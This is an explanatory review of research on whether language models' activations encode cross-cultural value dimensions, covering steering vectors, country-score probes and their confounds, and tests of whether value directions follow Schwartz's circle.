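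The scenarios could also have introduced the contrast. Gemini wrote all of them from a prompt that listed the ten items, each with a "low" and a "high" answer. Every low answer was traditional or survival-oriented, and every high answer was secular or self-expressive. The prompt also asked Gemini to record which option in each scenario belonged to each end of Dimension 1 and of Dimension 2. These instructions might well have led Gemini to write options that differ on both dimensions at once. In a dilemma about signing a petition, for instance, one character could defy an elder while the other defers. The average difference between such options would include respect for authority as well as political participation, and the vector would reproduce that mixture. To test this, researchers could have raters score every scenario on both axes, then rebuild the vectors from scenarios whose options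 differ on only one.

Another possible cause is the way choices are converted into coordinates. Both axes depend on the gap between the logits of A and B, so anything that makes a model less decisive moves it on both. Suppose a model favours the secular option and the self-expressive option with $P = 0.9$, a logit gap of 2.2. Steering that halves every gap to 1.1 reduces both scores to 0.75. The model appears more traditional and more survival-oriented, though it still prefers the same options. This would fit the puzzling direction of movement, since models that start in the secular and self-expressive corner move towards the middle as they become less decisive, which brings them closer to India and Vietnam.

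Dang and colleagues report that a negative $\alpha$ reverses the movement. Simple damage to the model is therefore an unlikely explanation, because it should shift the answers the same way whatever the sign. But the reversal could also occur if the direction makes the model more decisive at one end and less decisive at the other. Scenarios in which the unsteered model prefers the traditional option could distinguish these explanations, because a push towards tradition would strengthen those preferences, while a loss of decisiveness would weaken them.

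Changing the tone of instructions can also produce diagonal movement. When Nguyen and Ahmad made their instructions friendlier or more combative, without mentioning values, the average position of their models shifted towards both self-expression and secular-rational answers. One model moved 2.4 units, about as far as the most successful steering moved Gemma towards Mexico.

A standard control is to steer with random directions of the same length, at the same layers, and compute the same ratio of unintended to intended movement. The June paper and its appendices don't include this control. Without it, the ratios are hard to interpret, because random movement wouldn't give a ratio near 0. If a vector moved a model in a random direction on the map, the unintended movement would exceed the intended movement half of the time, so the median ratio would be 1. The consistent, overlapping paths suggest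 that the steering vectors don't move models randomly, but we can't tell how much of the overlap is specific to values.

Dang and colleagues also don't report the angle between their two vectors. If the vectors point in almost the same direction, the coupling is already present in the contrastive pairs or in how the model represents them. If they are nearly at right angles and still produce the same path on the map, the coupling arises later, in the layers that turn activations into a choice between A and B. One could also subtract from each vector the part it shares with the other and steer with the remainder. The whole experiment took about 18 hours on ordinary graphics processors, so none of these checks would have needed much computing time.

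## Country scores as labels for a probe

Dang and colleagues looked for the cultural map by steering models with dilemmas they had commissioned. A more direct search would train two linear probes, one to predict each of the map's two country scores from activations on text about that country. If the probes worked on countries they had not been trained on, their weights would give two candidate directions.

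As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment for either the cultural map or Hofstede's dimensions. The closest work is *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026), which compared distances between countries but did not train a probe on their scores.

They gave three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B) 9,261 everyday situations, such as what a host should do with a wrapped present. The situations were based on published profiles of 75 countries, and each prompt named the country. They recorded the activation at the prompt's last token, averaged it over all of a country's situations, and subtracted the average over all countries. This gave one list of numbers per country. Thailand's list, for example, describes how the model's activations for Thailand differ from the average. The distance between two countries was one minus the cosine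 of the angle between their lists.

For 43 of these countries, Arif and colleagues calculated a second set of distances from World Values Survey data. They described each country by its average answers to 33 questions and its two scores on the cultural map, and measured distances between these profiles in the same way. Over the 903 pairs of countries, the two sets of distances had a rank correlation of 0.34 for Llama, 0.28 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. Neighbouring countries tend to be close on both measures, so the researchers also removed the effects of physical distance, world region and subregion. The correlations fell to 0.25, 0.23 and 0.44, still far above those they got by shuffling the countries' labels.

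Because this method fits no weights to the survey data, it can't overfit the way a probe can. But only two of the 35 numbers are map scores, so a model could match the profiles fairly well without having anything like the map's axes. The match is also weak. With geography removed, the survey accounts for about 19 percent of the variance in Qwen's ranked distances, and 5 or 6 percent in the other two models' distances.

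Each country's average also comes from different situations, because the situations are drawn from that country's own profile. Samoa's include one about pointing at things with the chin. Two countries with similar customs would therefore have similar averages even if their names had no effect on the model. Repeating the comparison without country names in the prompts would show how much of the correlation comes from the situations.

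The evidence from text that models generate is less consistent. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether models produce similar text for countries with similar values. Text similarity had a slight positive correlation with similarity on Hofstede's dimensions and a slight negative one with similarity in the World Values Survey.

### What activations reveal about countries

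Models hold information about countries that a linear probe can read. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,334 statements about 22 countries, roughly half from an existing dataset and half written by GPT-4.1, and removed the countries' names. They then trained probes to identify which country each statement was about. For Gemma-2-9B, the macro-F1 score was above 30 percent at every layer and 53.2 percent at its highest, compared with 4.5 percent for guessing. (F1 combines the share of a country's statements that the probe finds with the share of its guesses for that country that are right, and macro-F1 averages this over countries.)

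A perfect score was impossible because many statements, such as one about the popularity of tea, fit several countries, and the 22 labels list England, Scotland and the United Kingdom separately.

Khanuja and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to find which features distinguish the countries. One feature, for olives and olive oil, was shared by Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. Another, for tea, was active for 18 of the 22 countries. Others responded to British political institutions or to Chinese place names. A probe could recognise Greece from such features without any information about how much Greeks trust strangers or how important God is to them. If the probe were trained on map scores, it could learn to give Mediterranean countries' scores to anything involving olives, although the scores would come from the training labels and not from the model's activations.

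*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) studies when country information affects a model's answers. GPT-4o answers orange when asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, but correctly answers green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. In tests with Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, an English prompt containing a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" produced more local answers than the same question asked in Turkish without that sentence. The gap was 35 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B and 22 for the larger Gemma-2-27B.

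Veselovsky and colleagues looked for where this happens by copying the last token's activation from a prompt with the country sentence into a run without it, one layer at a time. In Gemma-2-9B, the copied activation produced local answers mainly between layers 23 and 30 of 42. They also computed steering vectors from prompts with and without the country sentence. A vector built only from questions about first names raised the share of local answers to questions about cities from 43 to 67 percent.

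Veselovsky and colleagues built one vector by averaging over several countries, leaving out the one under test. It still raised the share of local answers from 55 to 69 percent for Russia and from 56 to 68 percent for Turkey. So these vectors seem to work partly by making the model answer as a local, whichever country the question is about. Since every question had one American option, the vector could also have meant "not American", but they saw a similar improvement when the options came from several countries. Either way, a direction can strongly affect cultural answers without placing any country on a scale.

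In *Entangled in Representations*, Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) turn activations into words. They take the activation from a model's answer to a question about, for example, holidays in Greece, and insert it into a second prompt that asks for a list of related cultural items. They did this for 14 cultures in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. As a check, they inserted random noise instead, and the items Llama listed became less relevant to the original question: average similarity fell from 0.33 to 0.15.

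The lists overlapped more for some countries than for others. Many items distinctive of China also appeared for South Korea, and many distinctive of Iran also appeared for Azerbaijan. When the same models answered multiple-choice questions, they chose a wrong answer from the right region only slightly more often than one from elsewhere (20 against 16 percent for Qwen). *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) places the main fault in a later step, where the model turns what it has represented into output, though a model could have both problems.

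Readable country information doesn't always affect an answer, either. Arif and colleagues took questions that Llama answered correctly when told only the country, and added a false statement about local custom. Llama then answered only 25.5 percent of them correctly. When they stopped the model from attending to the false statement, accuracy rose to 88.9 percent, which shows that the model still had the correct information but had followed the prompt instead.

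### Fitting scores by chance

A small example shows how a probe with enough weights can fit even random scores. Take three countries with activations of three numbers each, and roll a die to give each country a score:

| Country | Activation | First roll | Second roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| C | (1, 1, 0) | 5 | 2 |

A probe with weights (4, 1, 1) reproduces the first set of rolls exactly. For country A, it gives 4 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 6. The weights (−1, 3, 1) reproduce the second set exactly. Any other rolls would also have an exact solution, because the probe has three weights to adjust and only three scores to match. For a fourth country, D, whose activation is (1, 1, 1), the first probe predicts 6 and the second predicts 3, but both predictions are unrelated to D's own roll.

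A linear probe on Llama 3 8B has a weight for each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation, so with a hundred countries it has thousands more weights than labels. Researchers usually penalize large weights, which rules out the most convoluted solutions and can work well with little data. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) found in *Revealing economic facts* that a few dozen labelled examples were usually enough to train a good linear model of regional statistics on Llama's activations. A probe can therefore work with a small number of countries, provided that researchers test it on countries it was not trained on.

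Another common check is to train the same probe on shuffled labels. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) reports a probe that was 96.8 percent accurate at identifying the nationality of the persona a model was writing as, compared with 49.9 percent when trained on shuffled labels. This rules out a lucky fit, but it doesn't show what information the probe used. A probe that detected only continents would also outperform its shuffled version, because shuffling breaks the link between continents and scores too.

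### Wealth, religion, language and region

Rich countries tend to lie towards the self-expression end of the map, and Protestant countries towards the secular-rational end. Countries that share a language or a border often lie near each other. A probe that could detect any one of a country's wealth, religion, language or location would predict its map scores quite well.

Wealth can be read from a language model's activations. Buckmann and colleagues trained linear models on Llama's activations to estimate income, unemployment and other statistics for regions of the European Union, and tested them on countries left out of training. For the less familiar statistics, these estimates were usually better than the ones Llama gave in words. A much simpler source would probably be enough for countries. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) cites work from 2015 that predicted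 countries' GDP from static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it.

Splitting the countries at random does not solve this problem. If Norway is in the test set, Sweden and Denmark are probably in the training set, and the probe can predict Norway's score just from its resemblance to them. The map groups countries into about eight cultural zones, such as Protestant Europe and Latin America. If countries within a zone are nearly identical, a hundred countries provide little more than eight independent cases.

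Research on geography shows how misleading country scores can be as labels for a probe. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) trained probes to predict the coordinates of places from their names, and noted that a probe might only identify a place's country and predict that country's centre. Barenholtz tested this on the same data. A probe on Llama-2-7B explained 88 percent of the variance in the coordinates of new places, but giving each place its country's average coordinates explained 96 percent or more. Once he removed from the activations everything a country label could predict, the probe explained almost nothing. When he held out whole continents, its predictions were worse than placing every city at the continent's midpoint.

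The equivalent test for the map is to hold out a whole cultural zone, train on the others, and repeat this for each zone. This would be especially hard for zones at the edge of the map. Protestant Europe lies at the far end of both axes, so a probe trained without it would have to predict scores higher than any in its training data. A fairer measure for such zones is whether the probe orders the countries within them correctly. For example, it should place Sweden further towards self-expression than Germany without having been trained on either, which it could not do just by recognising that both are northern European.

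Wealth needs a separate control, because it varies within zones as well. A partial correlation estimates how strongly the probe's predictions $p$ would follow the survey scores $s$ among countries of equal wealth $w$:

$$r_{ps\cdot w} = \frac{r_{ps} - r_{pw}\,r_{sw}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{pw}^2)(1-r_{sw}^2)}}$$

Suppose a probe's predictions correlate at 0.8 with countries' self-expression scores. If the predictions and the scores each correlate at 0.85 with wealth, the partial correlation after controlling for wealth is (0.8 − 0.7225) / 0.2775, or about 0.28. Differences in wealth between countries would then account for most of the original correlation.

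Controls can also remove too much. The importance of God is one of the five items that define the traditional end of the map, so controlling for how religious a country is removes much of the dimension under study. It would be better to control for the main denomination, which leaves differences in devotion between, say, Poland and France. Inglehart and Welzel think that growing prosperity causes people to value self-expression, and if they are right, controlling for wealth also removes some real differences in values. A probe that still works after these controls would therefore be good evidence that the model represents values, but a failure wouldn't rule that out.

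Countries whose values differ from what their wealth predicts would help test whether a probe has learned values or only wealth. The United States is more traditional than most countries as rich as it is, while several formerly communist countries are more secular than their incomes would suggest. A probe that had learned only wealth would rate the United States too secular and those formerly communist countries too traditional.

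Changes over time might be even more useful, since a country's region and language stay the same while its values change. Daryani and colleagues computed each country's map position in each survey wave, using the same questions for a country every time so that its positions are comparable. A researcher could train a probe on some countries, then test whether it tracks another country's changes when the prompt names different years. The models' own estimates captured only part of these changes, so the probe would have less to detect, but if it succeeded, region could not explain the result.

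Any such study should include two baselines. One is the same probe trained on static word vectors, which explained about half the variance in Barenholtz's coordinates. The other is a probe trained on spelling alone, which *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) recommends for place names. The spelling of a country's name can indicate its region, as the ending "-stan" does.

### Do the scores mean the same thing everywhere?

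So far we have taken the survey scores as given. Political scientists disagree about whether the scores are comparable between countries at all, and a probe trained on them can't be expected to measure countries' values more accurately than the scores do.

The issue is measurement equivalence. The usual model of a survey answer treats it as the sum of a starting level, the person's underlying value multiplied by a weight, and an error:

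$$x_{ik} = \tau_k + \lambda_k\,\eta_{ik} + \varepsilon_{ik}$$

Here $\eta_{ik}$ is the underlying value of person $i$ in country $k$, $\tau_k$ is the country's starting level for the question, and $\lambda_k$ is how strongly the answer reflects the value there. National averages are comparable only if $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are the same in every country. Suppose people in two countries are equally willing to trust strangers, with an average $\eta$ of 0.3 and a $\lambda$ of 1. In one of them, people take "most people" to mean their neighbours, which raises every answer by 0.3, so $\tau$ is 0.3 there and 0 in the other. That country will score 0.6 and the other 0.3, although their people trust strangers equally.

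In a 2016 paper in *Comparative Political Studies*, José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested the World Values Survey's value dimensions for this kind of equivalence. They fitted the same measurement model to many countries at once and found that the items were not related to one another in the same way across countries. In their view, the scores are comparable at best among a small group of rich democracies.

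Welzel and Inglehart replied in the same journal that this was the wrong test. The map describes countries, and they argued that national averages can form a meaningful pattern even where individuals' answers do not. In their view, the right test is whether the national scores are related to other facts about countries as the theory predicts, such as how democratic they are. Similarly, a cost-of-living index can combine rent and bread even if households that pay high rents don't spend more on bread.

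This is a reasonable defence of the map as a way to compare countries. It is a weaker answer to the worry about particular questions, because some of them might predict democracy for reasons unrelated to values. For example, more people have signed petitions in places where it is safe to do so, whatever they value. Accurate predictions from a probe would therefore show that the model has information about how each country's people answer the survey, which may not be quite the same as information about their values.

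The reply also gives us less reason to expect to find the dimensions inside a model. If the pattern need not exist among individuals, it may not describe how any one person's values are organised, and a single model's choices may not follow it either.

### From many countries to one model

Patterns among groups can reverse among individuals. In 1950, William Robinson used American census data to show that states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. Immigrants had settled in states where literacy was high. Using group figures like these to draw conclusions about individuals is known as the ecological fallacy.

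A probe trained on country scores can lead to the same mistake. Its direction would reflect how text about one country differs from text about another. If a researcher applied it to one person's words, or to a model's advice about a family quarrel, the score would look like a measure of that person's or model's secularism, but it might actually measure how closely the text resembles text about Scandinavia.

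*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar step with answers instead of activations, by plotting invented individuals among the countries on the cultural map. This is possible because anyone can answer the map's ten questions. But a persona plotted near Poland resembles a national average, and many Poles are far from that average. To justify applying a country direction to individuals, a researcher could describe real respondents to the model, leaving out their answers to the ten questions, and check whether the direction ranks them in the same order as those answers do. The respondents would all come from one country, so that nationality couldn't explain the ranking.

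Something within one model also has to stand in for the countries. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) uses prompts for this. It gives eight models seven versions of a prompt, six that each name a country and one that names none, and treats each of the 56 combinations as a population with 50 completed surveys. But the 50 surveys from one model under one prompt differ only because tokens are sampled randomly, without the differences in life experience found among 50 Iranians. The differences between the prompted countries are more meaningful, though they reflect what the model has learned about those countries.

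Researchers can also treat each language as a population, on the theory that a model answering in Arabic draws on what Arabic speakers have written. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared the positions that models treat as politically neutral on 14 topics in 16 languages. The languages formed clusters, but these hardly matched the usual groupings of civilisations. On an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance, the median across 330 versions of the analysis was 0.03.

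One could also compare many models, each with its own default answers. This is the closest parallel to a survey of countries, but there are few independent models, and even these learn from much of the same text. The ten that Nguyen and Ahmad placed on the map are too few to estimate a dimension with any confidence.

A model with no country in its prompt has only one default position on the map, so it shows no variation along any dimension. Its choices do vary between situations, as it weighs loyalty against honesty in one dilemma and safety against freedom in another. This variation is closer to what Schwartz's theory describes, because the theory concerns how values compete when one person has to choose.

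## Do value directions form Schwartz's circle?

If a model has a direction for each of Schwartz's values, the angles between those directions should follow his circle.

Circular patterns had already appeared in models' answers. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) reports one in which risk-taking falls opposite rule-following. The evidence from inside a model was mixed. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten probes on Llama-2-7b-chat, each to distinguish texts that express a value from matched texts that express its opposite. The probes' directions tended to be similar for values in the same part of the circle, but they were also similar for some opposing values, such as security and self-direction. Jin and colleagues judged this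 from a chart of the similarities and didn't calculate how well the directions matched the circle overall.

In September 2026, Abootorabi and colleagues did calculate one, in their comparison of steering methods.

### The examples

Schwartz later split his ten values into 19, for instance by dividing security into personal and societal security. Abootorabi and colleagues use these 19 and a twentieth, "universalism: objectivity", which computational linguists added. It means the pursuit of truth and an unbiased view.

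Their dataset has 26,428 examples. Each consists of a question, an answer that expresses one of the values, and an answer meant to be neutral about it. Of these examples, 911 come from psychological questionnaires and the rest from a collection of 9,324 arguments that Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*. The arguments come from sources such as debates, newspaper editorials and religious texts, and three crowdworkers marked the values behind each one.

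Abootorabi and colleagues turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used the argument's reasoning as the answer that expresses the value. A language model, Gemma-4-26B, wrote the neutral answer using one of six strategies, such as doubting that a proposal is practical or pointing out its side effects. The researchers checked 100 of these neutral answers and judged 89 valid. Most of the others still expressed the value or differed too little from the human answer.

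The two answers therefore don't express opposite values, unlike the secular and traditional endings in Dang and colleagues' dilemmas. For example, one answer might appeal to caring while the other objects to the cost. Every pair also contrasts a person's argument with a machine's objection, whatever the value.

### Scoring the match

Abootorabi and colleagues sampled 200 examples for each value and kept a tenth for testing. Their simplest vector is the mean difference between the activations for the two answers.

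Anything common to all 20 contrasts makes all 20 vectors look alike. Take two vectors, (10, 1) and (10, −1). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.98, so they point almost the same way. Their average is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Abootorabi and colleagues subtract the average $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$ of all 20 vectors in the same way and then compute the cosine for each pair of values $a$ and $b$:

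$$E_{ab} = \frac{(\mathbf{v}_a-\bar{\mathbf{v}})\cdot(\mathbf{v}_b-\bar{\mathbf{v}})}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_a-\bar{\mathbf{v}}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}_b-\bar{\mathbf{v}}\rVert}$$

This step should remove most of the contrast between human arguments and machine objections. Jin and colleagues don't describe doing it. If they skipped it, that may be why security and self-direction looked alike in their model.

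The expected similarities come from placing the 20 values at equal distances around a circle, 18 degrees apart. If $k_{ab}$ is the number of steps between two values by the shorter route, then

$$T_{ab} = \cos(18^\circ \times k_{ab})$$

Caring for one's own group is next to concern for all people on the circle, so their expected similarity is cos 18°, or 0.95. Independent thought is five steps from dominance over others and ten steps from tradition, which is directly across the circle, so its expected similarity is cos 90°, or 0, with dominance and cos 180°, or −1, with tradition.

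Twenty values make 190 pairs. The score is the rank correlation between the measured and the expected similarities.

### Which vectors match

Abootorabi and colleagues tested seven steering methods, four of which start from a comparison of activations. One uses the mean difference, one compares sparse-autoencoder features, one rotates the activation towards the mean difference, and one moves the activation along a curved path towards the region where the value-expressing answers lie.

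The other three methods start from what the model outputs. The most direct adjusts a vector $\mathbf{v}$ step by step to reduce a loss, which for one example is

$$L(\mathbf{v}) = -\ln P_{\mathbf{v}}(\text{value answer}) - \ln\bigl(1 - P_{\mathbf{v}}(\text{neutral answer})\bigr)$$

Here $P_{\mathbf{v}}$ is the probability that the steered model assigns to an answer. If it assigns 0.6 to the value answer and 0.3 to the neutral one, the loss is 0.51 + 0.36 = 0.87. A vector that changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.33. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so all vectors that produce the same probabilities have the same loss. A second method trains a vector so that flipping its sign should reverse the model's preference. A third estimates how activations would shift if the model took one small training step.

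| Vectors | Qwen3.5-9B, base | Qwen3.5-9B, instruction-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average activation for the value answers) | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Compared: mean difference | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Compared: sparse-autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Compared: rotation | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Compared: curved path | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Optimised: direct | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
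| Optimised: reversible preference | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Optimised: one training step | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 |

The two groups don't overlap in any of the three models. In the base models, the optimised vectors match the circle less well than unsteered activations do.

Instruction tuning lowered every score in the one pair of models that Abootorabi and colleagues compared. They call this "value geometry drift". Most people use instruction-tuned models, so scores of 0.2 to 0.3 are more relevant to everyday use than the 0.5 in the paper's abstract.

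Scores rose with model size. For mean-difference vectors, they rose from 0.25 to 0.34, 0.41 and 0.46 as Qwen3.5 grew from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and from 0.13 to 0.41 as Gemma-3 grew from 1 to 12 billion. But Gemma-4-31B, a much more capable model, scored 0.38, slightly below Qwen3.5-4B's 0.41. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that good performance doesn't imply human-like value geometry.

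They also rank model families, but this ranking is less reliable. With mean-difference vectors, Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.37 in their comparison of families and 0.50 in their comparison of methods, which is enough to move it from behind Qwen3.5-9B to ahead of it. Since one model's score can vary by 0.13, a gap of 0.03 between two models is weak evidence that they differ. The steady rise within Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3 is harder to attribute to chance.

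To check that the result wasn't specific to Schwartz's theory, Abootorabi and colleagues also used moral foundations theory, which sorts six moral concerns into an individualizing group (care, equality) and a binding group (proportionality, loyalty, authority, purity). They built vectors from 1,200 examples based on Reddit comments, then subtracted the average cosine between vectors in different groups from the average between vectors in the same group. The difference was 0.04 to 0.10 for the compared vectors and −0.03 to 0.03 for the optimised ones.

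These differences are small on a scale where two vectors can differ by as much as 2. There are also only 15 ways to split six concerns into a pair and a group of four. Even if the theory's split separated the vectors best, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in 15, which is higher than the usual significance cutoff of one in 20. The check is therefore consistent with the main result but adds little to it.

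### What a correlation of 0.5 can mean

The square of 0.51 is 0.26, so the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the pairs' ranks. Abootorabi and colleagues point out that even human questionnaire answers form the circle only approximately, but without the score that human answers would get on the same measure, we can't say how far the models fall below people. Equal spacing is also an idealisation. Yeste and Rosso (2026) use the same kind of spacing in *Beyond Independent Labels* and call it one reasonable choice among several.

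An arrangement much simpler than a circle could also score this well. Suppose a model only separates two camps: benevolence, universalism, self-direction, stimulation and hedonism on one side, and achievement, power, security, tradition and the rest on the other. With 20 categories, these camps are exact halves of the circle. Give every pair within a camp a similarity of 1 and every pair across camps −1, with no order inside either camp. Of the 20 pairs that are one step apart, 18 share a camp. Of those five steps apart, 10 do, and of those ten steps apart, none do. The rank correlation with the circle works out at 0.55, higher than any score in the table. (This calculation is not from the paper.)

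Jin and colleagues found that the five values in the first camp, which Schwartz's theory groups under growth, had fairly similar directions in Llama-2.

Some results suggest a finer structure than two camps. When Abootorabi and colleagues plotted Llama's sparse-autoencoder vectors, values from the same quarter of the circle clustered together. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) also reports clusters that fit Schwartz's four groups, in a plane that holds 72.5 percent of the variance among ten value axes. Computing the rank correlation only for pairs within the same half would test this directly. The correlation would be about zero if the two camps had no internal order, and still high if the values formed a circle.

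Abootorabi and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for the score of 0.51, but that calculation wrongly treats the 190 pairs as independent observations. Each vector appears in 19 pairs, so moving one vector changes all 19. Ecologists face the same problem when they compare tables of distances between sites. According to the manual page for vegan's *mantel*, a function they use for this, significance cannot be assessed directly because N(N−1)/2 entries come from just N observations.

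The usual solution is to shuffle the labels. The researcher randomly reassigns the 20 value names to the 20 vectors, recomputes the score, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. Neuroscientists also use this test when they compare brain activity with models, and *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* calls it "definitely valid".

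As a rough estimate, if the vectors formed a perfect ring but the names fell on it in random order, a score of 0.5 or more would come up about once in 3,000 shuffles, while the reported p-value implies about once in ten trillion. A score of 0.22 or more, the result for unsteered activations, would come up about once in 50 shuffles, compared with the reported once in 500. The best of the compared vectors would probably still pass a proper test, but the evidence that unsteered activations contain the circle is fairly weak.

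Yeste and Rosso found that shuffling the order of values can also expose a false success. They trained a classifier to detect Schwartz's values in sentences and penalised wrong guesses more heavily the further they were from the right value around the circle. This reduced a measure of circular error from 0.134 to 0.131, but a circle with the values in random order reduced it more, to 0.127. If they had tested only the true order, they might have credited the theory with the improvement. In a second experiment, they used the circle to choose between combinations of labels, and only the true order helped.

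### Arguments with several labels

The match could also come from the training examples. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) reports that crowdworkers were asked to assign one to five values to each argument. Abootorabi and colleagues made a separate example for each label, which gave them 25,517 examples from at most 9,324 arguments. Each argument therefore appears at least 2.7 times on average, each time under a different value.

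Shared examples can make two vectors similar even if the model doesn't represent the two values similarly. Suppose that a quarter of the examples for caring are also examples for universal concern, and that the differences between the answers are otherwise unrelated. The two averages would then have a cosine of about 0.25, or somewhat less because the neutral answers differ. If crowdworkers tend to assign neighbouring values to the same argument, their labels will make the vectors' arrangement more circular.

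It isn't obvious that value directions form Schwartz's circle, because one argument can express values that are far apart on it. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues give the example of an argument that economic sanctions bring security and fair treatment, which is labeled with both societal security and universal concern. Those values are seven steps apart, so this overlap makes the directions less likely to form the circle. Another of their examples combines universal concern with dominance, which is nine steps away.

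Abootorabi and colleagues ran three checks, rebuilding all the vectors each time:

| Examples | Qwen, mean difference | Qwen, autoencoder | Qwen, unsteered | Llama, mean difference | Llama, autoencoder | Llama, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Fresh sample | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrased | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
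| Half single-label | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The optimised vectors stayed below 0.1 in every check.

Paraphrasing the questions and answers changed little, so the exact wording of the arguments isn't responsible. But a paraphrased argument about fairness is still about fairness, and it still appears under all of its labels. The fresh sample changed little either. It comes from the same collection, in which 7,368 of the 9,324 arguments concern just 71 topics, so the same debates recur. (For hedonism, the sample can't have been entirely fresh unless the researchers produced more examples, because the dataset has only 296 and the original sample used 200.)

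A value's vector can also encode topics that recur in the texts expressing that value. When Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o write texts about security without matching the contexts, words such as "digital" and "financial" appeared almost only in the texts that expressed the value. Of the 25 most frequent words in those texts, 22 were missing from the list for the opposite texts. Careful matching cut this to 8. In Abootorabi and colleagues' data, both answers respond to the same question, which removes some differences in topic but not those that arise when only the human argument brings something up.

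In the third and most relevant check, only about half of the examples carry one label, because some values have too few single-label arguments. Qwen's sparse-autoencoder score fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and its mean-difference score from 0.46 to 0.32. Abootorabi and colleagues reply that the unsteered score fell too, which suggests that the different mix of examples caused the drop, not the steering methods. However, the unsteered score is an average over the same arguments, so shared labels would have inflated it as well, and removing some of them would lower both the steered and unsteered scores.

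Shared labels may account for some of the match, but a fair amount of it seems to remain when there are fewer shared labels. Yeste and Rosso computed how often each pair of labels occurs together in their own data and used the result as an alternative to the circle. It would be easy to make the same table for these arguments and use a partial correlation, like the one for national wealth, to estimate how well the vectors match the circle after controlling for label sharing.

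### Steering one value and testing the others

If the arrangement affects what a model does, steering it towards caring should increase its preference for universal concern more than its preference for power. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this by steering towards each of the 20 values and measuring how the model's accuracy changed on the other 19, which gave 380 changes for each method. Accuracy is how often the model picks the answer that expresses the value over the neutral one.

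The researchers subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average response, because some vectors are strong on every test and some values are easy to raise with any vector. They then grouped the 380 results by distance around the circle, from one step to ten, and checked whether the average effect fell steadily with distance. A score of 1 means it fell at every step.

On Qwen, the compared vectors scored between 0.33 and 0.83 and the optimised ones between 0.08 and 0.20. On Llama, the compared vectors scored between 0.43 and 0.99 and the optimised ones below zero, so the optimised vectors tended to help distant values more than near ones. With only ten averages, a correlation usually has to exceed about 0.65 to stand out from chance, so the lower scores among the compared vectors are inconclusive, but the highest, 0.99, is far above that threshold.

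Abootorabi and colleagues describe this as lifting compatible values and suppressing opposing ones. Because they subtracted the averages first, a "suppressed" value may have risen, but less than usual. Suppose steering towards caring improves accuracy by 12 points on universal concern, by 4 on power, and by 8 on average. If all target values are equally easy to raise, the adjusted effects are +4 for universal concern and −4 for power, even though the model has also become more likely to pick the power answer.

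The shared arguments could also affect this test. An argument labelled with both values may help build the caring vector and then appear as a test question for universal concern. Unless the researchers kept such arguments apart, some of the transfer between neighbours would come from testing a vector on arguments used to build it. Each accuracy is also noisy, because a tenth of 200 examples gives only about 20 test questions, and one answer changes the result by 5 points. Averaging over many pairs reduces this noise.

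*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also found transfer between separate materials. It built vectors from moral foundations and tested how they changed 14 models' responses on a Schwartz questionnaire and on political ideology. Responses shifted in the direction that moral psychology predicts, but only in models where the vectors could also control answers about moral foundations.

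Across the seven methods and two models, the circle score predicted transfer slightly better than the gain on the target value did, with a rank correlation of 0.84 compared with 0.78. A difference that small means little with 14 data points. The advantage was larger, 0.18, on a measure that uses only the order of the effects.

### Steering without the circle

The optimised vectors lack the circular arrangement, and yet they steer. This table shows how far each method raised accuracy on the value it was aiming for, in percentage points:

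| Vectors | Qwen3.5-9B, base | Llama-3.1-8B, base |
|---|---|---|
| Compared: mean difference | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| Compared: sparse-autoencoder features | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| Compared: rotation | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| Compared: curved path | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| Optimised: direct | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| Optimised: reversible preference | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Optimised: one training step | 5.5 | 7.5 |

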